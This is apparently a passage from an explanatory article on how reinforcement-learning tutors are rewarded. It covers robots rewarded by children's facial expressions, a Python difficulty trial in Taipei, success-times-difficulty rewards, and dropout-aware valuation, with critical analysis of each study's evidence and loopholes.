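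| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.99 → 1.08 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.14 → 1.20 | 47.5% → 48.6% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.93 → 1.13 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.57 → 0.72 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.71 → 0.76 | 50.9% → 53.5% |

Every average improved, most clearly on second attempts. The gains in ability and session success were smaller, and in physics they were within the margin of error. Courses with a wider choice of help tended to benefit more.

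This is much stronger evidence than the army tutor's trial, and the ability scores suggest that the policy did more than help students correct their last mistake. But all the measures come from the same practice session, so they don't show whether students knew more science a week later. Random help was also a fairly weak baseline, since much of the available help worked no better than none. In estimates from the biology records, the learned policy scored 67.3% on second attempts and 0.112 on ability, compared with 61.5% and 0.089 for a policy that always showed a paragraph.

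### Why personalisation added little

The deployed policy gives the same help to every student who misses a particular question. Schmucker and colleagues tested whether tailoring the help to each student could work better. They examined about 7,500 forms of help and twenty facts about the student or the session, including ability, response time and confidence at the start. Personalised choices significantly improved students' second attempts for three forms of help and their ability for one, but did not significantly improve the combined reward or session success.

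Part of the explanation is that personalisation helps only if different students do best with different kinds of help. If a hint raises strong students' success by 20 percentage points and weak students' by 5, compared with the best alternative, both groups should still get the hint. Students' initial confidence was particularly uninformative, as the researchers found no form of help whose effect varied detectably with it.

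Noise may have hidden some useful differences. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the students takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and even overall effects on ability were hard to find. Most of the questions also tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues expect students to differ more in the help they need on questions that require deeper understanding. They conclude that better hints and explanations would probably help more on this platform than a more complex policy.

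## Robot tutors rewarded by children's expressions

Confidence ratings are of little use with four-year-olds, but a camera can score a child's expression many times a second without interrupting the game. Two studies from the MIT Media Lab used these scores as a reward. In both, young children practised language with Tega, a small furry robot. The first study rewarded the robot only for the child's expression, while the second also rewarded it for what the child learned.

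### A companion for learning Spanish words

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, had children aged 3 to 5 play a Spanish word game on a tablet, with Tega as their teammate. An animated toucan on the screen introduced the words, and the robot gave hints and reacted to what the child did. A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that analyses facial expressions. It estimated the child's valence, meaning how positive or negative the expression was, from −100 to 100, and the child's engagement, from 0 to 100. The robot received this reward:

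reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first term rescales valence to run from 0 to 100, so one point on the original valence scale adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 0.6 for one point of engagement.

After each task, the robot chose one of seven responses. Six combined a positive, neutral or negative mood with high or low energy, and the seventh was to do nothing. The robot might cheer, laugh, look frustrated, or yawn and say it was tired. Its choice depended on the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds, and whether the last answer was right. Together, these variables gave 24 possible states.

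The robot learned a separate policy for each child using SARSA, an algorithm that updates the estimated value of a response using the reward that follows and the estimated value of the next response chosen. At first the robot mirrored the child's mood, but leaned towards negative reactions when the child was wrong or off task. It then experimented, choosing 75% of its responses at random in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that. A control robot kept the mirroring policy throughout.

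The study ran for two months in three preschool classrooms, with up to seven sessions of several minutes each. Of the 34 children, seven completed fewer than three sessions, and nine were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. That left nine children in each group. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the control robot (p = 0.025). Both figures have a standard error of 6, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and most of the difference comes from the fall in the control group. A 25-point difference in valence changes the reward by only 5 points.

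As with SmartTutor, the nominal weights were a poor guide to what the reward encouraged, because engagement had the larger weight but the robot could hardly change it. Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's movements. Nodding and leaning in raised valence, and a sad display lowered it sharply. Only the yawn had a significant effect on engagement, which it lowered while raising valence. The researchers therefore expected the learned policy to affect only valence, and compared the groups on that alone.

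The children learned some of the Spanish words, especially those the game repeated most, but Gordon and colleagues did not report whether one group learned more than the other. It is also unclear whether the robot learned what each child liked. Its policies had not settled after seven sessions, and random responses may have helped simply by adding variety or by replacing some of the control robot's gloomy reactions to mistakes. A third group, with a robot that always responded at random, would have tested this.

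### A storyteller with a learning term

In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019), the robot told stories from picture books, asked questions along the way and then invited the child to retell the story. It chose among 81 books according to how hard their sentences were for that child, and no longer chose its own expressions.

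Each sentence counted as one action. Park and colleagues classified it by whether it contained a word the child didn't yet know and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level, which gave six types. The 20 states combined the child's response to questions with four levels of facial arousal, a measure of how active the facial muscles are. The reward gave equal weight to engagement and learning:

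reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

If n is the level of arousal, from 1 to 4, the engagement score was:

- 25 × n if the child answered the robot's question
- 25 × (n − 5) if the child didn't answer

The learning score came from the child's retelling:

- −100 if no phrase in it matched the story
- 0 for a matching phrase with only known words and easy grammar
- +50 for a phrase with either a new word or grammar at or above the child's level
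- +100 for a phrase with both

The researchers included engagement in the reward so that the robot wouldn't always choose the hardest story, but facial expression now mattered much less. After weighting, answering a question was worth 62.5 points more than not answering, while the difference between the stillest and the liveliest face was worth 37.5. The retelling could change the reward by 100. A child who looked thrilled but didn't answer had an engagement score of −25, while one who answered with an almost motionless face scored +25.

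The robot trained a policy for each child with Q-learning, which, unlike SARSA, assumes that the best-rated action will come next. The 67 children were 4 to 6 years old and either bilingual or learning English. One group heard stories selected by the learned policy, another heard stories in a fixed sequence, and a third had no robot. The robot visited the schools over three months, and children in the first two groups had six to eight weekly sessions with it. All the children took a test on 25 unfamiliar words that the researchers had added to four of the stories. For each word, they picked one of four pictures, so guesses would be wrong 75% of the time.

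| | Learned policy | Fixed sequence | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at the start | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Errors before | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| Errors after | 51% | 61% | 75% |

The difference between the two robot groups was significant (p = 0.028). If the children guessed whenever they didn't know a word, their final scores correspond to knowing about eight words with the learned policy and five with the fixed sequence. The paper's abstract also reports better use of the target grammar, but the results include no numbers for it.

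The evidence on engagement is harder to interpret. Wrist sensors measured higher skin conductance in children whose robot used the learned policy, which the researchers took as a sign of attention. But the difference was already present during the greeting, before the robot told that day's story. Perhaps these children were looking forward to the story, or differed from the others in some other way. They leaned forward more often during the stories, but they also leaned back more often.

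It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning produced the gain in vocabulary. Park and colleagues found that two children's policies ranked the same action highest in only 21% of states on average, and treated this as strong evidence of personalisation. With six actions, however, two random policies would agree about 17% of the time. Each child's policy was trained on about 423 sentences spread over 120 combinations of state and action, fewer than four per combination, so noise could account for many of the differences. The robot also kept a list of each child's known words and updated its estimate of the child's grammar after every retelling. A simple rule that used this information to pick slightly harder books might have worked just as well.

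Maidment, Yu and colleagues, in *Building a Reinforcement Learning Environment from Limited Data*, object to training directly on pupils in this way because it takes months and exposes children to poor actions by the robot. They instead trained their own robot in a simulation built from 14 recorded sessions with pairs of students, so the quality of its policy depends on how well the simulation imitates real pupils.

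### What a camera can miss

Affdex produced scores only when it detected a face. In the Spanish study, the tablet lay on the table between the child and the robot, and the phone stood beside the robot. A child who turned away out of boredom, or bent over the tablet to concentrate, could leave a gap in the data. Smoothing the scores over 20 frames, as Gordon and colleagues did, removes brief glitches but can't recover expressions made while no face was detected.

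Children also differ in how much emotion their faces show. The Spanish robot used the same cut-offs for everyone and counted valence at or below −33 as negative. It never detected a lasting negative state in any child, so it couldn't learn how to respond to one. The children may have been content, or the software may have missed quieter signs of distress. Park and colleagues divided the arousal scale according to each child's range in the first session. This is fairer to children with less expressive faces, but a first meeting with a robot may be unusually exciting, which would make the child's later expressions score too low.

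The robot might also learn to amuse. The yawn in the Spanish study is a small example of how valence and engagement, the two parts of the reward, can move in opposite directions. It would increase the reward whenever valence rose by more than three times as many points as engagement fell. Gordon also told Neuroscience News, in *Social Robot Helps Kids Learn Through Personalized Interactions*, that children began hugging the robot and copying its expressions. A robot that smiles could therefore earn reward when the child smiles back, whether or not the child is enjoying the lesson. The software that read the children's expressions for the reward also measured the outcome, so the trial had no independent check on their mood.

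In the game, the toucan controlled the Spanish words, so the robot couldn't gain reward by making them easier or leaving them out. In the storytelling study, both robots were equally expressive, and the learned policy affected only the choice of book. A tutor that can choose between a joke and an exercise has more scope to entertain instead of teach. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a study of a robot tutor that recognises learners' states, cites earlier work in which a robot's social behaviour harmed children's learning. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024), a review, concludes that good feelings about learning with a robot don't necessarily mean good learning, and vice versa.

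A tutor should still pay attention to how children feel. *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions for Children* (2021) cites evidence that expert human tutors give children's emotional goals as much attention as their learning. But a tutor can use children's expressions as information without being rewarded for changing them. In *Affect-Aware Student Models for Robot Tutors* (2016), MIT researchers used expressions to improve estimates of what a child knew. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) describes a language-model tutor that receives information about the student's expression in its prompt.

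### When confusion helps

Some frowns accompany useful learning. According to research cited in *VAD-Net* (2025), a paper on recognising facial expressions in education, learners can feel joy when work goes smoothly and anxiety when they face difficulties they can't resolve. A robot rewarded for joy would favour smooth work. But *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes several experiments in which people learned more after becoming confused.

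Confusion is probably a negative feeling, and its most reliable facial sign is a furrowed brow. Suppose the software gives a confused child a valence of −40 and a smiling child +40, and both have an engagement score of 60. Under the reward from the Spanish study, the robot earns 48 points for the confused child and 64 for the smiling child. The storytelling reward might be no lower for the confused child, because facial arousal can be high during a frown as well as a smile.

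In three of the experiments, learners discussed flawed research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. Sometimes the characters contradicted each other, and the learner had to decide who was right. The program later corrected all the false statements. Learners who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more than they did from discussions without contradictions, and did better on tests with very different studies. Learners who weren't confused learned about as much as they did without contradictions.

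In another experiment, learners received feedback that some of their correct answers were wrong. They took longer over their next responses and spent more time reading an explanation. Again, only those who said the feedback had confused them learned more than people who received accurate feedback.

The researchers controlled the contradictions and the false feedback but couldn't assign people to be confused. Those who noticed something was wrong may already have been more attentive. D'Mello and Graesser credit the thinking that confusion prompts rather than the feeling. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, likewise writes that learners must work to resolve their confusion before they can benefit from it.

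In one experiment, people studied how everyday devices such as doorbells and toasters work and then tried to diagnose a fault. Afterwards they watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been at each moment. Those whose confusion peaked and then declined did better on a comprehension test than those whose confusion kept rising. Confusion that lasts too long can turn into frustration, and continued frustration into boredom. D'Mello and Graesser don't recommend deliberately confusing students who are struggling, poorly motivated or likely to drop out.

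They also think frustration is unlikely to bring the same benefits as confusion. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) found that students who worked with examples containing errors showed more of both feelings than students who solved ordinary problems, but also learned more. This finding is compatible with their view, because the errors could have improved learning despite the frustration they caused. Other unpleasant feelings can interfere with learning more directly. Lodge et al. (2018), in *Understanding Difficulties and Confusion*, point to extensive research on the harm that anxiety does to mathematics learning.

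A reward based on the child's face at a single moment can't distinguish confusion that will soon pass from confusion that will last. A designer could subtract reward only if the confusion continued beyond the first few minutes. D'Mello and Graesser propose a similar range, in which the problem is puzzling enough to notice but not bewildering, and the confusion lasts long enough to prompt some thought but not long enough to become frustration. They haven't measured these limits, though, and expect them to vary with the person and the task. Asking students isn't a reliable way to find them. Among 1,167 responses that students typed to a computer tutor, the researchers found only one that explicitly mentioned being confused. It is more practical to test whether the student can solve a similar problem alone soon afterwards.

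### The European ban

In the European Union, schools can no longer use this kind of reward in ordinary lessons. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, posture, voice and typing rhythm. They give these examples:

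| Use | Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| A school infers students' interest and attention | Prohibited |
| A school assesses students' wellbeing or motivation | Prohibited, because this isn't a medical reason |
| A person uses an emotion-reading language app outside school | Not covered by this ban |
| A school requires students to use the same app | Prohibited |
| Software infers emotions from the content of written text | Not covered by this ban |
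| Software helps students with autism | Can qualify as a medical use |

The ban has no age limit, and the guidelines specifically mention detecting emotional arousal in students. The ban would therefore cover both MIT rewards if a school used the robots in its regular teaching. The exceptions don't include parents' consent, which both studies obtained, or a wish to keep children happy.

The guidelines give two main reasons: students have little power to refuse a system their school has chosen, and the scientific basis for reading emotions is weak. Expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Adjusting the scale to each child, as Park and colleagues did, deals with only part of that variation.

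Some cases remain uncertain. The European Commission distinguishes detecting a smile from concluding that the person is happy, and counts only the second as emotion recognition. A developer who rewards a robot for smiles without labelling them as happiness could therefore argue that the robot doesn't recognise emotions. That defence would be weak, because the only obvious reason to reward smiles is to treat them as a sign of how the child feels. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the law doesn't clearly separate mood from emotion, or specify how it applies when reading emotions is only a secondary function. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

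Where the child uses the tutor matters too. *Development, Deployment and Evaluation of Personalized Learning Companion Robots* (Breazeal, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a later project that placed robots in both classrooms and homes. In the EU, a family could still choose an emotion-reading robot for home use, but the Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering distance learning. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, and a July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for such systems to 2 December 2027.

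The exemption for text is important for newer tutors because it lets a language-model tutor infer frustration from a student's typed messages, though not from the student's face or typing rhythm. The inference could be equally wrong in each case. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises developers of tutors to examine the intended use and the source of the data before they deploy emotion recognition.

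The storytelling robot could do without its camera more easily than the Spanish tutor, whose entire reward came from the camera. Facial arousal could change the storytelling robot's reward by at most 37.5 points, out of a possible range of 200. If arousal were fixed at its midpoint, the engagement score would be +62.5 for an answer and −62.5 for silence, and the score for the retelling would stay the same. The developers would also have to remove facial arousal from the robot's description of the child's state. A trial comparing this version with the original, outside the EU or under suitable research rules, would show whether the camera had helped the children learn any words.

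## Choosing the difficulty of exercises: the Taipei Python trial and two related rewards

A tutor can also earn its reward by setting exercises of the right difficulty. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range of tasks that learners can manage with help but not yet alone the "zone of proximal development". A tutor rewarded for staying in that zone gains nothing by making every exercise easy, though a tutor rewarded for playing time might, in a game like Battleship Numberline. But designers have to decide where the zone lies for each learner, and small choices in the formula can change how often the learner fails.

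In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a tutor with high-school students in Taipei who were learning Python. The course had ten modules, each with a bank of 40 problems at four levels: easy, medium, hard and very hard. Students usually had to solve 15 problems per module and couldn't move on until their answer was right. A chatbot gave hints and explanations. The learned policy only chose the level of the next problem.

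### One point for the expected level

If the levels run from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), the reward for each problem is:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × |chosen level − expected level|

A problem at the difficulty the student should get earns a reward of 1, a problem one level off earns 0.75, and a very hard problem given to a student who should get an easy one still earns 0.25.

The expected level comes from a model of the student's effort, meaning the number of serious attempts the student would need on a standard problem. In the model, effort starts high and falls towards a minimum that differs from student to student. The program calculates how much of this gap remains:

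remaining gap = (current effort − minimum effort) / (initial effort − minimum effort)

| Remaining gap | Expected level |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Easy |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | Medium |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | Hard |
| Up to 0.2 | Very hard |

If a student started at six attempts, now needs four and will eventually need two, the remaining gap is 0.5, so the expected level is medium. Everyone starts with a gap of 1, including students who already need few attempts. The reward therefore depends on each student's own progress, not their ability compared with other students.

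Chung and colleagues chose not to reward mastery directly because they thought this would overlook whether students were engaged and found the problems challenging yet rewarding. They set the thresholds by hand, using data from a pilot study. The reward contains no measure of engagement or learning, so the tutor will follow the thresholds even if they are wrong.

The model also assumes that harder problems teach more. Each problem multiplies the remaining gap by e^(−τ(1.2 + level)), where τ (tau) is the student's learning speed, between 0.1 and 0.5. Under this formula, the slowest possible learner should get five easy problems, two medium and two hard ones, and very hard problems from the tenth onwards. The fastest should get one easy problem, one medium one and then only very hard ones. (In the trial, every student also had to solve at least two problems at each of the three upper levels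 in every module, so the real sequences differed.)

Because of this, the bad policy of setting 15 very hard problems in a row earns a high reward. The tutor loses reward on the first few problems, but the model soon predicts very hard problems anyway. The total is 12.75 out of 15 for the slowest learner and 14.25 for the fastest. When Chung and colleagues trained a different algorithm, PPO, on the same reward in simulation, it learned to choose the hardest level every time. They corrected this by applying the penalty for starting too hard on each of the first three problems, not only the first.

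### Estimating what the student knows

The tutor can't observe a student's effort or learning speed directly. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not and updates the probability that it has been learned after every right or wrong answer. This method didn't suit the course, because students' first attempts at a program usually failed, often because of a typing error, and they always got it right eventually.

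Counting attempts is more informative, but some students keep submitting almost the same code. A language model therefore read each student's submissions and counted only those that changed the logic or approach. The number of these meaningful attempts explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw count.

The program keeps a list of possible student profiles, each with an initial effort, a minimum effort and a learning speed, and gives each one a probability. After every problem, it raises the probability of the profiles that predicted the observed number of attempts well. For example, suppose a student has an initial effort of six attempts and a minimum of two, and learning speeds of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely. After one easy problem, the model predicts an average of about 5.0 attempts for the slow learner and 3.8 for the fast one. If the student needs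 only two, the probability that they are the fast learner rises from 50% to 66%.

The program simulates 50 possible futures for each of the four levels, looking ten problems ahead without discounting. It then picks the level with the highest average total and repeats the calculation after the student's next answer.

Looking ahead made little difference in simulation. The planner earned an average reward of 0.942 per problem, while a version that considered only the next problem earned 0.931. That isn't surprising, because the reward already specifies the best level once the program knows the student's state. Starting without data from earlier students lowered the average more, to 0.843. The results therefore depend mostly on the designers' thresholds and the estimate of the student's knowledge, and reinforcement learning adds relatively little. However, the simulation used the same assumptions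 as the planner, so these figures don't show how well either version would suit real students.

### The trial in ten schools

The programme ran for about five months in 2025 and led to a government-endorsed certificate that students could use in college applications. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, half got adaptive difficulty levels and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard in each module. Both groups had the same lectures, chatbot and number of required problems. At the end, students took a written exam at school without devices. Some had finished the first modules more than two months earlier, so the exam is a much better measure of learning than a student's next answer in a practice session.

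The main analysis covers 770 students. It leaves out 94 who didn't take the exam and 29 whom the organisers had flagged for cheating. It also leaves out 154 final-year students, for whom the adaptive part started a month late, about halfway through their shortened course. The two trial groups lost almost the same share of students.

| Students | Adaptive minus fixed, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
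| Main analysis (770) | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| With controls for background and school (716) | 0.150 | < 0.05 |
| Including final-year students (924) | 0.116 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Beginners only | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Students who already knew some Python | 0.008 | 0.94 |

An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is modest but useful, since it required no extra lessons or work for teachers. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.30. Excluding final-year students seems reasonable, but it wasn't among the preregistered exclusions, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level when those students are included. The gap between beginners and more experienced students is also only suggestive (p = 0.066).

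Chung and colleagues equate the effect with six to nine months of schooling, based on estimates that students gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations per school year on general tests. A course usually has a larger effect on its own exam than on a general test, so this comparison probably overstates the tutor's benefit.

### Did engagement cause the improvement?

Students with adaptive levels solved about as many problems as the others, but they spent more time on them and made about 77 more attempts each, or about one extra attempt for every two of the roughly 150 required problems. A language model also rated their conversations with the chatbot higher, based on whether students asked for explanations rather than answers.

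Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether this extra engagement explained the exam results. They first estimated how much the adaptive tutor increased time or attempts, and then how exam scores varied with time or attempts among otherwise similar students. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the improvement that would have come through engagement, and the rest of the improvement is the direct effect.

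| Measure of engagement | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | 0.193 | −0.031 | 0.162 |
| Number of attempts | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.162 |

On the face of it, engagement explains the entire improvement. (The two indirect effects overlap, because more attempts take more time, so they can't be added together.)

The first half of this argument is solid, because random assignment makes it very likely that the adaptive levels caused the extra time and attempts. The second half relies on a correlation. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to spend more time, and determined students may both work longer and do better for other reasons. The researchers controlled for motivation, but only as students had reported it in a survey. They found that the indirect effect would disappear if unmeasured influences on engagement and on exam scores had a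 correlation of about 0.3, which they call moderate. They don't claim that the mediation results are necessarily causal.

A more basic problem is that extra time and attempts may not indicate engagement at all. The adaptive group got harder problems on average, which take longer, and students had to solve each one before moving on. In the researchers' own model, the expected number of attempts is four times as high for a very hard problem as for an easy one. The additional attempts could therefore reflect difficulty more than interest, and a frustrated student would make them as readily as an absorbed one. Players of Battleship Numberline could leave at any time, so the time they spent was at least voluntary.

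Chung and colleagues argue that harder problems alone don't explain the improvement. In their pilot, some students received problems at random difficulty levels, and difficulty had no significant effect on exam scores (p = 0.28). But that analysis included only 28 students, and its best estimate was a gain of 0.42 standard deviations per level. At that rate, raising the average difficulty by just over a third of a level would account for the whole effect in the main trial. Their better argument is that harder problems in the pilot seemed to help mainly students who already knew Python, while in the main trial beginners benefited.

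A third group, in which each student gets the sequence the tutor chose for someone else, could settle the question. This group would see the same mix of difficulty levels as the adaptive group, but the exercises wouldn't be matched to the individual. If it did just as well on the exam, the higher difficulty would be responsible.

The mediation result also doesn't justify rewarding a tutor for time on task, because the tutor could increase that time by giving confusing instructions or problems far beyond the student's ability.

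### Earlier trials of adaptive sequencing

In 2019, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed the trials that compared sequences of instruction learned through reinforcement learning with other sequences. More than half found a significant advantage for reinforcement learning. It worked best where theories from psychology and education limited what the algorithm could do, and the reviewers advised against relying on data alone. The Taipei tutor fits that pattern because its reward comes almost entirely from a theory about suitable difficulty.

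Chung and colleagues started from this review and listed 31 comparisons in real educational settings, including later ones and some that didn't use reinforcement learning. They classified 14 as finding a significant benefit, 12 as finding none, and 5 as having mixed or conditional results. They point out that many of the successful trials used a weak baseline, such as a random sequence, or measured something other than learning.

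Five trials on the list compared adaptive sequences with an easy-to-hard, spiral or rule-based order and measured test scores. None found a significant difference, but each had only 69 to 212 students. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 700 students per group, so these trials could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Taipei.

Even the Taipei trial, with about 385 students per group, would miss a true effect of 0.15 nearly half the time. Significant results from trials this small tend to overstate the effect, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. A second trial might well find a smaller benefit.

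### Rewarding progress instead of a chosen level

The Taipei designers had to specify how quickly students should advance. An older approach, described in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) by Clément and colleagues, relies more on the student's results to set the pace. The tutor favours whichever activity currently brings the most learning progress. An expert supplies the activities and, if necessary, rough limits on their order.

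Suppose the tutor measures progress on each type of exercise by comparing the share of right answers in a child's last four attempts with the share in the four before. On one type, the child has gone from one right answer to three, so progress is 0.5. On an easier type the child got all eight right, and on a harder type all eight wrong, so progress on both is 0. The tutor chooses the type with progress of 0.5. It needs no threshold to find an exercise of suitable difficulty, because exercises that are too easy or too hard produce no improvement.

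The disadvantage is noise. A child who isn't learning and always has a 50% chance of success will still show progress of 0.5 or more about one time in seven. A longer comparison would be more reliable but would take longer to reflect a change in the child's performance.

Clément and colleagues tested two versions of the idea with 400 children aged 7 and 8 in 11 schools. The children practised breaking numbers into parts by paying with money on a tablet. One version, ZPDES, is named partly after the zone of proximal development. The other, RiARiT, also uses information about which skills each activity involves. In Chung and colleagues' list, the results against an expert's sequence are mixed, while a later trial with 265 second-graders found a significant benefit.

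### Success multiplied by difficulty

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, propose a reward that needs only the student's answer and the difficulty of the exercise:

- right answer: difficulty − floor
- wrong answer: 0

The floor is the difficulty of the easiest exercise available. Easy exercises earn little even when the student succeeds, and very hard ones earn nothing most of the time. The tutor should therefore settle on exercises that are hard but that the student can still solve.

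Where exactly it settles depends on the floor. Girard and colleagues use the Rasch model, which puts students and exercises on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When difficulty equals ability, the chance is 50%. The expected reward is this chance multiplied by the distance from the floor. For a student with an ability of 0, it works out as follows:

| Difficulty | Chance of success | Expected reward, floor −3 | Expected reward, floor −2 |
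|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| −0.44 | 61% | **1.56** | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | **1.00** |
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 0.81 |

For the same student and the same table of exercises, the best exercise is one the student solves about 61% of the time with a floor of −3, and 50% of the time with a floor of −2. Adding a single very easy exercise to the bank would make the tutor choose easier exercises, even if nobody ever used the new one.

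At the best difficulty, the chance of failure multiplied by the distance from the floor always equals 1. This follows from setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero. The formula gives the ideal success rate for any floor, including those in the four sets of records that Girard and colleagues used:

| Records | Floor | Best success rate at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pix, digital skills | −4.75 | 73% |
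| RoboMission, programming | −3.70 | 67% |
| ASSISTments 2015, maths | −1.76 | 47% |
| ASSISTments 2009, maths | −1.29 | 40% |

So a typical student would fail 27% of the time on one platform and 60% on another. Nothing about learning or motivation in the two subjects justifies that difference.

By the same calculation, weaker students get exercises that are harder for them. With a floor of −3, the success rate that maximizes expected reward is 75% for a student with an ability of 2 but only 36% for one with an ability of −2. The weaker student is closer to the floor, so easy exercises earn very little reward, and the tutor can expect more from harder ones despite the higher risk of failure. Most teachers would probably do the opposite and make sure that struggling students succeed fairly often.

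A designer could avoid both problems by choosing a target success rate directly, perhaps a higher one for students who are close to giving up. That choice would still need evidence from later tests, but everyone could see it.

Girard and colleagues estimated from the records how much reward new policies would earn, without testing the policies on students. On three of the four platforms, the best policies improved on the existing ones by 22.5% to 38.9%, and the improvement on ASSISTments 2009 was small. The researchers acknowledge that the reward measures success at a suitable level of challenge rather than learning gains, so a school can infer very little about exam results from a 38.9% increase.

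Another risk is overestimating how well students will cope with harder exercises, as the Rasch model apparently did on the ASSISTments 2009 records. It predicted that the ideal policy would earn 0.787, compared with an estimated 0.641 for the existing policy. An estimate based on students' actual answers gave the supposedly ideal policy only 0.537.

### Learning that depends on the student staying

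Another option is to reward measured improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, by Bassen and colleagues, describes a scheduler for online courses that did well against two other strategies on a combination of learning gains, number of assignments and dropout. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* explains that the scheduler's reward was based on the difference between tests taken before and after the course. But students who drop out never take the second test, so a policy can pursue large gains for those who stay while many others leave.

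Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, build the risk of dropping out into the calculation of future rewards. They replace the fixed discount factor γ with p, the estimated probability that the learner will continue after this particular exercise:

value = reward now + p × value of what follows

Suppose a policy produces a learning gain of g in every session, and the learner returns after each one with probability p. The expected total is g + pg + p²g + …, which equals g / (1 − p). The average number of sessions is 1 / (1 − p). Here are three invented policies:

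| Policy | Gain per session, g | Staying probability, p | Average sessions | Total learning | Value if γ is fixed at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 3 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 10 | **300** |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 0.90 | 10 | **15** | 150 |
| Gentle | 0.5 | 0.95 | **20** | 10 | 50 |

An algorithm with a fixed discount factor and no model of dropout selects the demanding policy, because it calculates future learning as if every learner will keep coming back. An algorithm rewarded for the number of sessions selects the gentle policy. One that multiplies future learning by the learner's chance of staying selects the moderate policy, which teaches the most in total.

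Engagement counts in this calculation only because it makes further learning possible. If g is 0, the total is 0 no matter how long the learner stays, so a tutor can't build up reward by endlessly encouraging students, as SmartTutor did in simulated sessions that always lasted 150 steps.

Encouragement can still be worthwhile when a learner is at risk of not returning. Under the moderate policy, a learner who stays can expect to gain another 15. On a bad day, an ordinary exercise might teach 1.5 but leave only a 50% chance of the learner returning, so it is worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 9. An encouraging session that teaches nothing but raises that chance to 95% is worth 0.95 × 15 = 14.25. On a normal day, the exercise is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15, so the tutor goes back to teaching. It doesn't need a separate weight for engagement to make this distinction.

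### An English vocabulary tutor in simulation

Zhai and colleagues applied the method to MaiMemo, an Asian app for learning English words. They had more than 23 million records from 33,700 learners who had received words in random order. For each word, the app asked whether the learner remembered it and then showed its meaning. The researchers used these records to build a simulator that predicts what learners will remember and when they will quit.

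The immediate reward has two parts. The first is the probability that the learner had forgotten the word before the review. The second is the increase in the memory's half-life, which is the time until the chance of remembering falls to 50%, multiplied by a weight that the researchers chose by testing different values. If a word has a half-life of four days and the learner reviews it after four days, the first part is 0.5. If the review extends the half-life to eight days, the second part is four days times the weight.

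The first part gives credit each time someone relearns a forgotten word but subtracts nothing for the forgetting, so a tutor could earn that credit repeatedly by letting the same words lapse. The second part counteracts this by rewarding reviews that make memories last.

In the main test, 1,000 simulated learners tried to learn 1,000 words in 28 days, with 150 exercises a day. All of them, including those who had quit, then took a simulated exam.

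| | New tutor | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the course | 31.1% | 11.2% |
| Exam score | 55.9% | 22.4% |

The researchers removed three components one at a time and found that the staying probability mattered most. In one simulated example, the tutor without it gave the learner many new and difficult words early, and the learner quit. The full tutor began with easier words and raised the difficulty gradually.

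Including dropouts in the exam makes the comparison fairer than testing only those who finish. But no real learners used the tutor. The researchers trained it in one simulator and tested it in another, which had the same design but was built from different learners' records. If that design exaggerates how much difficult words increase dropout, both simulators will share the error. The 2019 review recommended checking policies in ways that don't depend heavily on a single model of the student, and that advice applies here.

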